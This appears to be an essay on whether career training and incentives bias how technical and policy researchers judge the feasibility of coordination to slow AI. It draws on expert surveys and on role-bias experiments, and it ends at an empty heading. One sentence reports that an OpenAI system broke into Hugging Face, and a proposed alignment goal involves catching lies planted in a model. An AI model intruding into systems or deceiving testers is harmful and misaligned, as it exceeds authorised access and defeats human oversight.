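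In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) defines an irrelevant influence as anything that has affected a person's belief without bearing on whether it is true. Her main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements that depend on facts about the world, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because having gone to Oxford was no reason to think the distinction sound.

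One could reply that he had good arguments and should count himself lucky to have studied in the right place. Vavova thinks this is sometimes a terrible answer. She imagines an experiment in which you read some data and become convinced that pets help elderly patients. The experimenters then tell you that they used hidden images to make half the participants misread the data, and that they can't say which half you were in. You can't reassure yourself by reasoning that, since pets do help and you believe they do, you must have been in the unaffected half.

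The experimenters' message matters because it makes it probable that you are mistaken. Anybody might have been brainwashed, but that possibility alone is no reason to change your mind. Vavova concludes that you should revise your confidence to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken, meaning a reason that doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments that led you to it. In the pet experiment, you should become less confident, but in other cases whether you should become more or less confident depends on how the influence has affected you.

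Suppose a colleague tells Ruth that she is pessimistic only because of her job. If he has no evidence that such jobs distort judgment, he has raised a possibility, and she can reasonably keep her view. If he shows her that similar jobs have made similar people too pessimistic, she has an independent reason to doubt herself. She can't dismiss that evidence by repeating her argument about copied models, because it casts doubt on how she weighs that argument. She could point to a good record of predicting political events, if she has one.

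Cohen's case was worrying partly because he thought Oxford and Harvard trained philosophers equally well. Ruth and Martin need not think that computer science and political science are equally good preparation for judging a treaty. But if either of them thinks their own training is better, they need a reason other than the fact that it led them to the right answer about treaties.

According to Vavova, White thinks discoveries like Cohen's are troubling only because they reveal that other intelligent people disagree, or would have disagreed. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but there would still be a problem. If Ruth says a treaty is infeasible because of her shares, and Martin says so because of his access to ministers, their agreement shouldn't reassure either of them.

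Most real cases are less clear than the experiment with hidden images. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, argues that such influences can matter even when they don't make a belief unjustified. Ruth might reasonably keep her opinion but ask someone with different incentives to check it before she advises a funder.

### How much to discount a biased adviser

A funder who consults Ruth has a simpler problem, because the funder can treat her opinion as evidence and ask how often she would give it if it were wrong. Suppose the funder starts out thinking it 50% likely that a certain agreement is infeasible. An unbiased adviser says "infeasible" 80% of the time when that is true and 30% of the time when it is false. If she says it, the chance that she is right is

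(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.4 / 0.55 ≈ 73%

If bias makes her readier to say "infeasible", so that she says it 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the same calculation gives a 60% chance (0.45 / 0.75) that she is right when she says it.

| Adviser | Says "infeasible" when that is true | Says "infeasible" when that is false | Chance that it is infeasible if she says so | Chance that it is feasible if she says so |
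|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 80% | 30% | 73% | 78% |
| Biased | 90% | 60% | 60% | 80% |

The biased adviser's pessimism is still some evidence that the agreement is infeasible. If she said "infeasible" whatever the truth, the funder should stay at 50%. Her answer would be evidence for feasibility only if she were more likely to say "infeasible" when the agreement was feasible, and ordinary bias doesn't have that effect. A critic who argues that the agreement must be feasible because she would have said "infeasible" anyway commits the genetic fallacy.

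The funder may not know whether Ruth is biased. If there is a 50% chance that she is, she says "infeasible" on average 85% of the time when it is true and 45% of the time when it is false, so hearing it raises the funder's belief that she is right to about 65%. Suspected bias reduces her influence about half as much as proven bias would.

The biased adviser's opinion carries the most weight when she says the agreement is feasible. She says so 40% of the time when it is true and only 10% of the time when it is false, so the funder's belief in feasibility rises from 50% to 80%. This statement against her interest is strong evidence mostly because she is a fairly good judge. An unbiased adviser who said the same thing would raise the figure to 78%. The extra 2 points come from the assumption that bias suppresses half of her mistaken judgments of feasibility but only three sevenths of her correct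 ones. That seems plausible if, as Kunda argues, people find it harder to reason their way around strong evidence. If bias suppressed both equally, the figure would be 78%.

To make the calculation, the funder also has to know which way the adviser leans. That may be fairly easy with Ruth, because a slowdown would probably cost her money. Martin has incentives in both directions, so when he calls the agreement feasible, the funder may not be able to tell whether he is speaking for or against his interest.

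## Whether technical and policy people really judge feasibility differently

Ruth, Martin and their estimates are invented. Finding out whether real technical and policy researchers disagree about how feasible coordination is would require asking both groups the same question about it, which nobody seems to have done. Several surveys come close, but most were about what people would fund, trust or support. Those answers don't show what people think is feasible, because someone can support a treaty she expects to fail.

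### What safety leaders would fund

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risks, asked attendees to pick up to three of 14 sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to have their answers published. They most often picked advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the US. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth.

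This result is surprising if people in the field think coordination is hopeless, but the organisers asked about priority, which depends on neglect as well as tractability. Suppose an attendee thinks that doubling the 600 or so people in technical work would solve 10% of the alignment problem, while doubling the 80 at advocacy organisations would solve 2% of the coordination problem. She considers technical work five times as tractable, but if the two problems matter equally, she should still think one extra advocate does about one and a half times as much good as one extra technical researcher.

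Some attendees did reason this way. One said their answers about spending mostly reflected which causes seemed neglected. Another wanted much more spent on slowing or pausing AI. They fully agreed that this was "a heavy lift", but thought the difficulty was outweighed by how fragile every alternative that kept AI development at full speed was.

Readers had two main objections to the results. One critic said the organisers had mostly invited people from one cluster of opinion, which he guessed accounted for about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The organisers had also put memos arguing for particular priorities on the reading list before presenting the results as the views of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. Another reader named five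 groups with distinct views, including campaigners for a pause and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of them were decently represented.

The same critic found it unclear what the organisers meant by "on the current margin". Some attendees may have assumed that spending on every cause could grow, and others that spending more on one cause meant spending less on another. This makes it hard to interpret the answers to a separate question, on which attendees leaned very slightly towards spending less on the risk of misaligned AI taking over. The ambiguity matters less for the ranking of sub-fields, because attendees could choose only three and had to leave others out.

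The published results don't show how answers varied by profession. If the people who picked advocacy were mostly advocates, they may just have favoured their own kind of work. Their answers would be much stronger evidence if they were mostly technical researchers, who would have been choosing against their own interests. Either way, a fairly influential group was no longer neglecting politics in the way Grace had described in 2022.

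That change had started by 2024. The people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) were most excited about interpretability, governance research, and behavioral tests that don't involve looking inside the model. Asked about the safety movement's mistakes, some said it had ignored policy, while others said it had campaigned for an unhelpful pause. These answers are also about priorities. Someone who calls a pause unhelpful may think it was impossible or that it would have done harm.

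### What security practitioners think would work

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 people with experience in areas such as defence, diplomacy, intelligence and technology policy. Most (87%) had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. The respondents are more like the officials who read Martin's memos than like Martin.

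The respondents rated several ways of reducing catastrophic risk from AI on a scale from 1 (not effective) to 5 (highly effective). International coordination came last, with 44% rating it highly. Testing and evaluating models came first, followed by technical safeguards. The overview gives 79% and 74% for these two, but the detailed findings give 74% and 69%. Either way, both were at least 25 points ahead of international coordination.

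If careers simply made people favour their own kind of work, we would expect roughly the opposite, since few of these practitioners build technical safeguards and more than a quarter named diplomacy as an area of expertise. But people in national security have other incentives. Someone who has spent twenty years planning for competition with China may find cooperation hard to imagine, or awkward to recommend.

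The ratings are also hard to interpret. A respondent who gave international coordination a 2 might think that governments would never agree, that they would agree and then cheat, or that even a treaty everyone obeyed would not address the real danger. Only the first two are judgments about feasibility. Someone who gave technical safeguards a 5 may have assumed that every company would use them.

Asked separately whether the US should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 61% said yes, 10% said no and 17% were uncertain. Most of the others gave qualified support, and some of them doubted that anyone could design or enforce such agreements. If the same people answered both questions, at least 17% must have supported arms control without rating international coordination highly. These views can be consistent, because an agreement on weapons might be useful without preventing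 a catastrophe, and negotiations can be worth trying even if they will probably fail.

The sample is not representative. The researchers invited 350 people through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered $150 to each person who finished. All respondents were based in the US, and people who already considered AI an important issue were probably more likely to take part. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top.

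The Future of Life Institute supported the survey and was a partner in the project. It had published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A funder with that aim would presumably have wanted international coordination to do well, so the institute's involvement is little reason to doubt that coordination came last. Its involvement is a better reason to look carefully at the survey's high estimates of the danger.

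Opinions may have changed since the survey. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili's reminder that the survey closed in mid-July, right before an OpenAI system broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

### What surveys of AI researchers asked

A 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences found that they had a lot of trust in international organisations to shape AI in the public interest. This is some evidence against the idea that a technical education makes people contemptuous of such bodies. However, a researcher can trust the United Nations to mean well and still doubt that it could restrain anyone. The survey also took place three years before ChatGPT, when limits on AI development were a much more remote idea.

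Later surveys were bigger but mostly about other things. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks should have a higher priority. These last two questions were about preferences and priorities, so the answers don't show whether the researchers thought anyone could slow progress.

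AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives results from the next survey in the same series, which again mainly covered how fast AI will advance and how good or bad the effects will be. Both surveys recruited people who had published at top AI venues, so they can't show whether policy researchers would have answered differently.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did compare people by job, though all of them had a background in AI. The 111 participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for three of them:

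| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

None of the nine statements is about coordination. The closest question was about when people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. These answers show what respondents wanted, but not whether they expected to get it.

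Still, Field's results suggest that we should not treat technical researchers as a single group. Academics and safety researchers may have taken similar courses, but their average answers on whether the risks are overstated differed by 1.7 points out of a possible 4. A survey comparing "technical people" with policy researchers could therefore get quite different results depending on how many of the technical people worked on safety. It would also need to measure how dangerous respondents think AI is, because someone who thinks the danger is small has little reason to work out how a treaty could succeed.

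The comparison relies on very few people. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. All nine averages for the safety researchers match whole numbers divided by seven, so they probably come from seven people, most of whom had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge. Even with a random sample of seven, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 37 points.

### Forecasts of what governments will do

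A few studies did measure something closer to a feasibility judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030, and a 75% chance by 2034.

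Those who expected a restriction early pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model and to powers the EU would gain in August 2026. Those who expected it later argued that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order didn't count because the models were already public.

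These experts clearly think it is possible for governments to limit AI. But it is much easier for one government to block one release than for several to agree to slow down, and blocking a release could even be a way to get ahead of the others. The forecast also isn't a judgment of tractability, because it doesn't show how much the chance would rise if the effort doubled.

The published highlights do not break down this forecast by profession. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel, however, it found that the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy experts differed little. This is slight evidence against the idea that the professions see the whole subject differently, but those forecasts were largely about AI progress, so the groups could still disagree about treaties.

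Other evidence suggests that technical and policy people sometimes do differ. Melissa Hopkins, a health security adviser quoted by Mauro, was surprised by how many national security practitioners agreed that AI increases the risk of biological weapons. She had heard less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. However, she was comparing a survey with her own conversations, and the question was about a risk, not whether a treaty is feasible.

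Forecasters at a workshop on AI policy also considered coordination directly. The workshop's report came out after a 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause. The forecasters were moderately pessimistic about the chances that leading AI companies would coordinate to slow the race, and pessimistic about a treaty that included the US and China. This is the attitude Grace complained about, but the overall forecasts don't show whether technical people were more pessimistic than policy people.

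In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, 43% of experts said that a binding international treaty would concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands. The question was about a treaty's effects, so the answers don't show how likely the experts thought such a treaty was.

### Two ideas of coordination

Technical and policy people may also mean different things by "coordination". The alignment writer Wei Dai noticed this when he read a small sample of unpublished documents by AI governance researchers. These researchers all seemed to assume that a company could make advanced AI both safe and competitive by spending a reasonable amount on safety, so coordination meant stopping companies from skimping on safety to get ahead. But technical researchers were discussing the possibility that no feasible amount of spending would be enough, in which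 case the world would at some point need to coordinate to limit, slow or stop AI development.

One person who replied had the same impression of governance people who weren't closely involved in alignment. Another, whose view was about midway between Dai's and a typical governance researcher's, put the chance of extreme cooperation at about 5%. This person wanted more people to work on it but was happy for a sizeable share of governance researchers to keep working on less extreme, more likely measures.

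Suppose Ruth and Martin both think there is a 60% chance that companies will accept a minimum standard for safety work and a 5% chance that governments will jointly halt the most dangerous projects. If a survey asks how likely "coordination" is to succeed, Martin may take the word to mean the company standard and answer 60%, while Ruth takes it to mean the government halt and answers 5%. The survey would then show a large disagreement, even though they agree on how likely each outcome is.

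This kind of disagreement could arise without biased training or incentives. Governance researchers might plan for the milder kind of coordination because nobody has told them how hard alignment looks. Someone in AI safety had privately admitted to Dai that they had little idea how their research would lead to safe, competitive AI. As far as he knew, they hadn't written anything like that publicly.

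In 2023, someone who had talked to about five people in or close to government noticed a similar mismatch, but it separated those people from both technical researchers and policy researchers at organisations linked to effective altruism. The people near government mainly wanted to make sure that every big company paid for safety, while both groups of researchers thought something much more drastic might be necessary. If this small sample is typical, dealing with officials every day could matter more than having studied politics or computer science, so a survey should compare people who do with people who don't.

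### What AI companies' staff and executives did in 2026

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, addressed partly to the US government, appeared in July 2026. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, over 1,000 researchers and engineers from leading AI companies signed it. The letter warned that AI capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" and called for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately.

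Technical people at the companies that a slowdown would affect most were therefore willing to ask for coordination in public, in contrast to the reluctance to discuss the subject that Grace described. But a signature doesn't show how likely the signer thinks success is. An engineer who gave the effort a 5% chance might still sign, since signing takes a few minutes and the stakes are high. The signers also asked for help developing tools, and some may think a slowdown is infeasible until those tools exist.

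Signing the letter may not have gone against the signers' financial interests. A slowdown could make their shares worth less, but one that applied to everyone could also help some companies. The leader might keep its lead without spending as much on computing, and a company that had fallen behind might have time to catch up. Rules that are expensive to follow can also keep out new competitors. Employees also risk less by signing a letter with a thousand colleagues than by resigning alone. Their support would be more convincing if they called for limits that would hurt their own employer more than its rivals.

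*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that two of the executives in Grace's question about a mutual pause, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured slower development but were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible. Both were scientists before they ran AI companies, and both now deal with governments regularly, so their doubts could come from either experience. The doubts are also convenient, because an executive who thinks a slowdown isn't feasible can support one and still keep building.

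In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first step, which doesn't depend on anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed about pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. So two competitors could quickly make the same promise, though it didn't require either to slow down. Evaluators could make a later agreement easier to check, but neither company had yet shown that it would slow down if the other did.

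### The survey nobody has run

A useful survey would ask both groups about both problems, using goals that are equally precise and of similar size. The goals would need dates and a clear test of success. For example:

| Size of goal | Alignment | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | By 2028, a published method catches 90% of the lies that testers plant in a new leading model | By 2028, the five leading AI companies share reports of serious incidents |
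| Ambitious | By 2032, an independent panel accepts a method for keeping AI systems more capable than their developers under control | By 2032, the US and China have a binding limit on AI development in force, with inspections |

Before seeing any results, people from both groups should debate and agree on whether the two ambitious goals are similar in size.

Participants would estimate each goal's chance of success if effort continues as planned and if it doubles. Suppose Ruth says that doubling the effort would raise the chance of the ambitious alignment goal from 20% to 26%, and the chance of the agreement from 4% to 5%. Doubling would then cut the chance of failure from 80% to 74% for alignment, a relative reduction of 7.5%, and from 96% to 95% for the agreement, a relative reduction of about 1%. She therefore considers alignment roughly seven times as tractable. If Martin's ratio were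 close to hers, their disagreement about careers would have to come from something else, such as which field they think is more neglected.

The question about an agreement should also have two parts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) separates the political feasibility of a halt (getting enough countries to agree) from its technical feasibility (having mechanisms that could enforce it). Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 40% chance that countries would agree and, if they did, a 10% chance that anyone could enforce the agreement, while Martin puts the figures at 10% and 40%. Both put the overall chance at 4%, so their answers to a single question would match, even though each is more pessimistic about the part they know best. They might both be too optimistic about the other's field, or expertise might make obstacles look larger than they are.

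*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes a related survey of AI experts in the US and China about the risks and the most promising ways to address them. It expects many contradictory answers, but hopes to find unexpected agreement within and between the two countries. Including both countries would also be valuable in a survey about feasibility, since an American researcher's view of what China would accept may be little more than a guess. But the proposed questions would not show how likely respondents think an agreement is.

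Participants should report their education separately from their present job, since some lawyers work at AI companies and some engineers work at think tanks. Field asked only about current work. Field also asked how familiar people were with eight technical terms. Adding arms control terms would show whether the participants most pessimistic about treaties know much about them.

Even researchers who specialise in forecasting can misdescribe what survey answers mean. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that participants had estimated which scenario would best match reality, but the report presented their answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. The institute agreed to correct this. Researchers running a survey about AI treaties could easily make a similar mistake if they asked whether coordination is "realistic" and reported the answers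 as forecasts.

If answers were close to evenly split, the researchers would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference. Only about 500 people do non-technical work in AI safety, so about 35% of them would have to respond. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had a response rate of 32%, and Field had one of about 10%. The researchers would probably need to include policy experts from outside AI safety. Their answers could also show whether people in the field have persuaded one another of the same opinion.

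## Whether training and incentives change judgments or attract people who already hold them

Even if a survey found that technical researchers were more pessimistic about coordination than policy researchers, it would not show why. Ruth's doctorate and salary might have changed her mind, or she might have held the same view at seventeen. The cleanest test would be to randomly assign several hundred school leavers to machine learning or public policy, then ask them all about an AI treaty ten years later. Nobody could run that experiment, but researchers have run much smaller versions, in which law students, business students or competitive debaters were randomly assigned to one side of an argument. None of the studies below tested AI researchers, so they are only indirect evidence about Ruth and Martin.

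### How to separate training from selection

Random assignment controls for selection because the people assigned to each side start out, on average, with the same views. It can also reveal bias when nobody knows the right answer, as Spamann (2020) explains in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*. If two groups differ only by chance and have seen the same evidence, a systematic difference between their predictions means at least one group is wrong, but it doesn't show which. Only one group may be biased, or both may be biased in the same direction, one more than the other.

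This reasoning doesn't work for Ruth and Martin, who chose their careers and have read different things. Either of them could be right to disagree with the other.

When nobody can assign people at random, researchers can follow them over time. Ifcher and Zarghamee describe how several studies have done this with economics students. The researchers measure the difference between economics students and others at the start of their courses, which is the selection effect. Then they check whether the two groups change by different amounts, which is the training effect. If *T* is the average answer of technical students, *P* is the average answer of policy students, and 0 and 1 mark the start and end of their degrees, then

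selection effect = *T*₀ − *P*₀

training effect = (*T*₁ − *T*₀) − (*P*₁ − *P*₀)

Suppose technical students give a binding AI agreement a 12% chance when they begin their training and an 8% chance when they finish, while policy students go from 20% to 22%. The final gap is 14 points, of which 8 existed before training and 6 resulted from it. Technical students becoming less hopeful accounts for 4 of those 6 points, and policy students becoming more hopeful accounts for the other 2. Attributing the whole gap to computer science training would therefore make its effect look more than three times as large as it is.

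The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without any courses. That could easily be false, for example if a frightening new model came out and technical students understood it sooner.

Training can also appear to change judgments when some people leave. Suppose half of 100 technical students put the chance at 20% and half put it at 4%, for an average of 12%. If 25 of the hopeful students switch to another subject, the average among those who remain falls to about 9%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing each student's final answer with their first.

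### Learning your side before or after reading the case

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on taking sides. Autor's lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006) describe the design. Participants read 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. They guessed how much a judge had awarded and earned a small bonus if they came within $5,000. Then they negotiated in pairs for up to 30 minutes, one as the motorcyclist and one as the driver, and both lost money to legal fees until they agreed.

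Everybody knew that the other side had read the same pages. Some participants learned their role before reading the case. Others read it and made their guesses first, then learned their role just before negotiating. All of them had the same financial reasons to want a good settlement when they negotiated, so the groups differed only in when they learned their role.

Pairs who knew their roles while reading disagreed more about the judge's award and settled less often. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, calculate that knowing the roles first widened this disagreement by about 0.93 standard deviations, a large effect, but only 94 people took part. When Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, the effect on the predicted award was 0.39 standard deviations.

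Hippel and Hoeppner regard their replication as a success because the results went in the same direction as the original, but their Bayesian analysis mostly supported the hypothesis of no effect on settlement. They also found that how participants weighed the legal arguments fully explained the effect of knowing their role. This suggests that participants took in the evidence differently and weren't just stating a tough position for the negotiation.

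The original experimenters expected this because they thought it was easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate afterwards. If that applies to AI, a student who studies arms control before choosing a career is in a better position than Ruth, who first read about treaties after several years at an AI company. But the experiment held knowledge constant, while Ruth's career has taught her more about AI than the student knows, so the student's estimate might still be worse.

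Reading more may not protect Ruth either. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) studied a simulated wage negotiation in which failing to agree led to a costly strike. People's ideas of a fair outcome favoured their own side, and more background information about the dispute increased this bias. The evidence on an AI treaty is far more complicated than the evidence in a road accident or a wage dispute, so it leaves more room to emphasise convenient facts. But bargaining reduced the bias in their experiment, which is a reason for technical and policy researchers to argue with each other directly.

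### Law students after 40 minutes

Spamann's experiment was closer to professional work. Over six semesters at two leading American law schools, 391 students argued a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading. In each group of three, one student represented the government, one represented the defendant and one acted as a judge. Afterwards they predicted in an anonymous survey which side would win.

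About 50% of the students who had represented the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had represented the defendant and 40% of the student judges. Most of the students had known their role for 40 minutes or less.

Spamann points out that a 30-point gap could arise even if 70% of the students were unaffected. Similarly, a moderate average bias among AI safety researchers might come from a minority whose jobs strongly affect their judgment.

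The bias also persisted after the students had finished arguing, when they had nothing to gain from favouring their side. For this reason Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning". He thinks arguing may have distorted how the students saw the evidence, and that the distortion remained.

This complicates one of the tests of incentives, whether people become more hopeful about a slowdown after leaving an AI company. If Ruth resigns and is still pessimistic, her job may still have caused her pessimism, because even after selling her shares she would keep the arguments she had spent years rehearsing.

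There is little evidence that a ten-year career has a much bigger effect than a 40-minute exercise. In one semester of Spamann's study, students received their roles five days in advance, and the gap was 29 points, almost the same as in the other semesters. But he did not randomise the length of preparation, and that semester had only 75 participants, so he could have missed a moderate effect of time. He also cites an earlier study of moot court competitions, in which students typically spent over 30 hours on a case and showed a similar bias.

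The biggest difference from AI safety is that the participants were doing a lawyer's job, arguing that one side should win. Ruth's job is to find out whether models lie, and she may go months without saying anything about treaties. The experiment is more relevant to people who regularly defend a position, such as an advocate at ControlAI, a company's public affairs staff or a researcher writing a grant application.

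### Debaters who came to believe their side

Competitive debaters also have to defend positions they didn't choose. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The organisers randomly assigned each team to support or oppose a motion on a subject such as freedom of movement in the European Union, and gave the teams 15 minutes to prepare.

Just before speaking, the debaters answered three kinds of questions. They estimated the probability that factual statements were true, such as whether more than 35% of British respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area. They estimated how likely teams on their side were to win most of the parallel debates in other rooms, so confidence in their own speaking ability shouldn't have affected the answer. They also divided money between a neutral charity and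 one connected with the motion.

Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups had the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, those assigned to the supporting side were about 7 percentage points more likely than those on the other side to believe facts that helped it. The groups' confidence about the other rooms also differed by about 6 points. Both effects were roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The groups did not clearly differ in how they divided the money.

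The debaters then listened to the other side for an hour. Afterwards they could list more arguments against their own position, but the gap in factual beliefs narrowed only to about 5 points, and the gap in confidence grew to about 8. Neither change was statistically significant. At the two online tournaments, the researchers asked about the facts again after the preliminary rounds, and about 80% of the gap remained on the second day.

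Debaters could win 5 euros on some questions and 50 on others, and a more accurate answer gave them a better chance of winning. The larger prize had no clear effect on the bias. This counts slightly against the hope that AI researchers will judge coordination objectively because so much depends on it. But 50 euros is a very small incentive compared with avoiding a catastrophe, and the debaters had only a few minutes to answer.

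The gap in factual beliefs was about 10 points among less experienced debaters and about 4 points among more experienced ones, but experience made no difference to the gap in confidence about which side would win. An AI treaty raises both kinds of question. How many specialised chips a hidden data centre would need is a factual question, while predicting whether governments would agree to inspections is more like guessing which side will win a debate.

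We can roughly estimate how much an effect of this size would matter for a treaty. Suppose a statement has a 50% chance of being true, and bias moves one person's estimate to 46.5% and another's to 53.5%. That changes the odds by a factor of about 1.15 each way. If the true chance of a treaty is 10%, the same change in odds gives estimates of about 8.8% and 11.3%. Such a small difference would hardly affect anyone's choice of career, and it couldn't make a reasonable prospect look hopeless.

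A career might have a much larger effect than one debate, because debaters argue for different positions from round to round, while Ruth has been on the same side for years. Schwardmann and colleagues found that disagreements between left-wing and right-wing debaters shrank during the debates, but disagreements between the assigned sides did not. They suggest that disagreement persists when people keep having a reason to persuade, and Ruth has one every time she applies for funding.

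Laboratory studies have generally found bigger effects. Averaged over all three kinds of question, the effect on debaters was about a fifth of the average in seven earlier experiments. Schwardmann and colleagues think the difference might be due to publication bias or to earlier researchers picking topics on which people were easy to sway. The effect also varied a lot between motions. For factual beliefs about using private military companies against terrorism, it was more than three times the average. Applying any single number from this research to AI treaties would be unwise.

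Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side also received higher scores from the judges. This shows how incentives can select for people who already hold a belief. Suppose a campaign group promotes its most convincing speakers, and sincere believers are more convincing. After a few years its senior staff will be unusually hopeful about politics, even if working there never changed anyone's mind. An alignment organisation that promotes people who give inspiring talks would have the same problem.

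### When expectations affect the evidence

The debaters and law students worked from evidence that didn't depend on what they believed. People in AI safety produce some of their own evidence, for instance by meeting officials and noticing how they react.

Autor's notes describe an experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky in which students played detectives questioning suspects about a mock theft of $100. The experimenters told some detectives that 80% of suspects were guilty and others that 20% were. Other people who listened to recordings of the interviews judged 40% of suspects guilty when the detective had expected guilt, and 30% when the detective had expected innocence. They also thought suspects facing a suspicious detective sounded more defensive.

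The 10-point difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, so it could be due to chance. If the effect is real, something similar could happen in a minister's office. A researcher who expects officials to dismiss extinction risk might mention it briefly and apologetically, and the officials might then dismiss it. Her colleagues would hear an accurate report of the meeting and become more pessimistic. An advocate who expected a good reception could have the opposite experience, and both would think they had learned something about officials.

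### Economics students and the prisoner's dilemma

These experiments show how a temporary role can affect people, but they don't test the effects of studying for a degree. The most relevant research on education is about economics students, who learn early that a rational player defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, compared economics students with other students. According to Mind Hacks' *Does studying economics make you more selfish?* (2013), the economics students defected 60% of the time and the others 39%. Part of the gap arose because more men study economics, and men had behaved more selfishly in earlier experiments. After allowing for this, economics students were still 17% more likely to defect.

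Frank and colleagues acknowledge that this difference doesn't show that economics courses cause selfishness, because more selfish people may choose economics. Ifcher and Zarghamee report that the 1993 work found the difference in the prisoner's dilemma was partly a selection effect, while surveys about honesty provided evidence of a training effect. Mind Hacks adds that students cooperated more the longer they had been at university, so higher education in general doesn't seem to make people less cooperative, though the students may simply have been maturing.

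Later research has also produced mixed results. Ifcher and Zarghamee describe a 2011 study by Bauman and Rose of students' donations to charity. Economics students differed from other students from the start, which is a selection effect. Over three years, the researchers found a training effect among non-majors who took some economics courses, but not among economics majors.

One possible explanation for that pattern is that majors, though they take the most courses, already held the view the courses encourage and had little room to change. If machine learning works the same way, researchers who studied only people with doctorates would find no training effect and might wrongly conclude that technical courses never affect judgment. They would also need to study people who took one or two courses and then went into law or government.

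Choices in the game are weak evidence of what students expect from other people, because an economics student could defect while fully expecting her partner to cooperate. Etzioni (2015) notes that a much higher proportion of the economics students explained their choice by the rules of the game rather than by ideas such as fairness. They may have been applying what they learned in class and not thinking about their partner at all. A tractability judgment is about what other people will do, so the closest evidence comes from surveys of how much cooperation students expect.

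Even a change in those expectations might be an improvement. Yezer et al. (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation*, argue that researchers should compare students' expectations with reliable measures of how often people really cooperate. If 40% of people would keep a wallet they found, a course that raises students' estimate from 20% to 40% makes the students more cynical but also more accurate.

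The same applies if Ruth's training made her more pessimistic about a treaty. The law school and debating experiments avoid this problem because a coin toss contains no information about insider trading or immigration, whereas a computer science degree teaches people about AI.

Another reason to apply these results cautiously is that economics courses deal explicitly with self-interest and cooperation, whereas a machine learning student may never hear either mentioned in a lecture. If several years of studying self-interest have only a modest and disputed effect on cooperation, it would be surprising if several years of studying neural networks had a large one. The people a student spends time with might influence her more than her coursework does.

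### People who chose their own side

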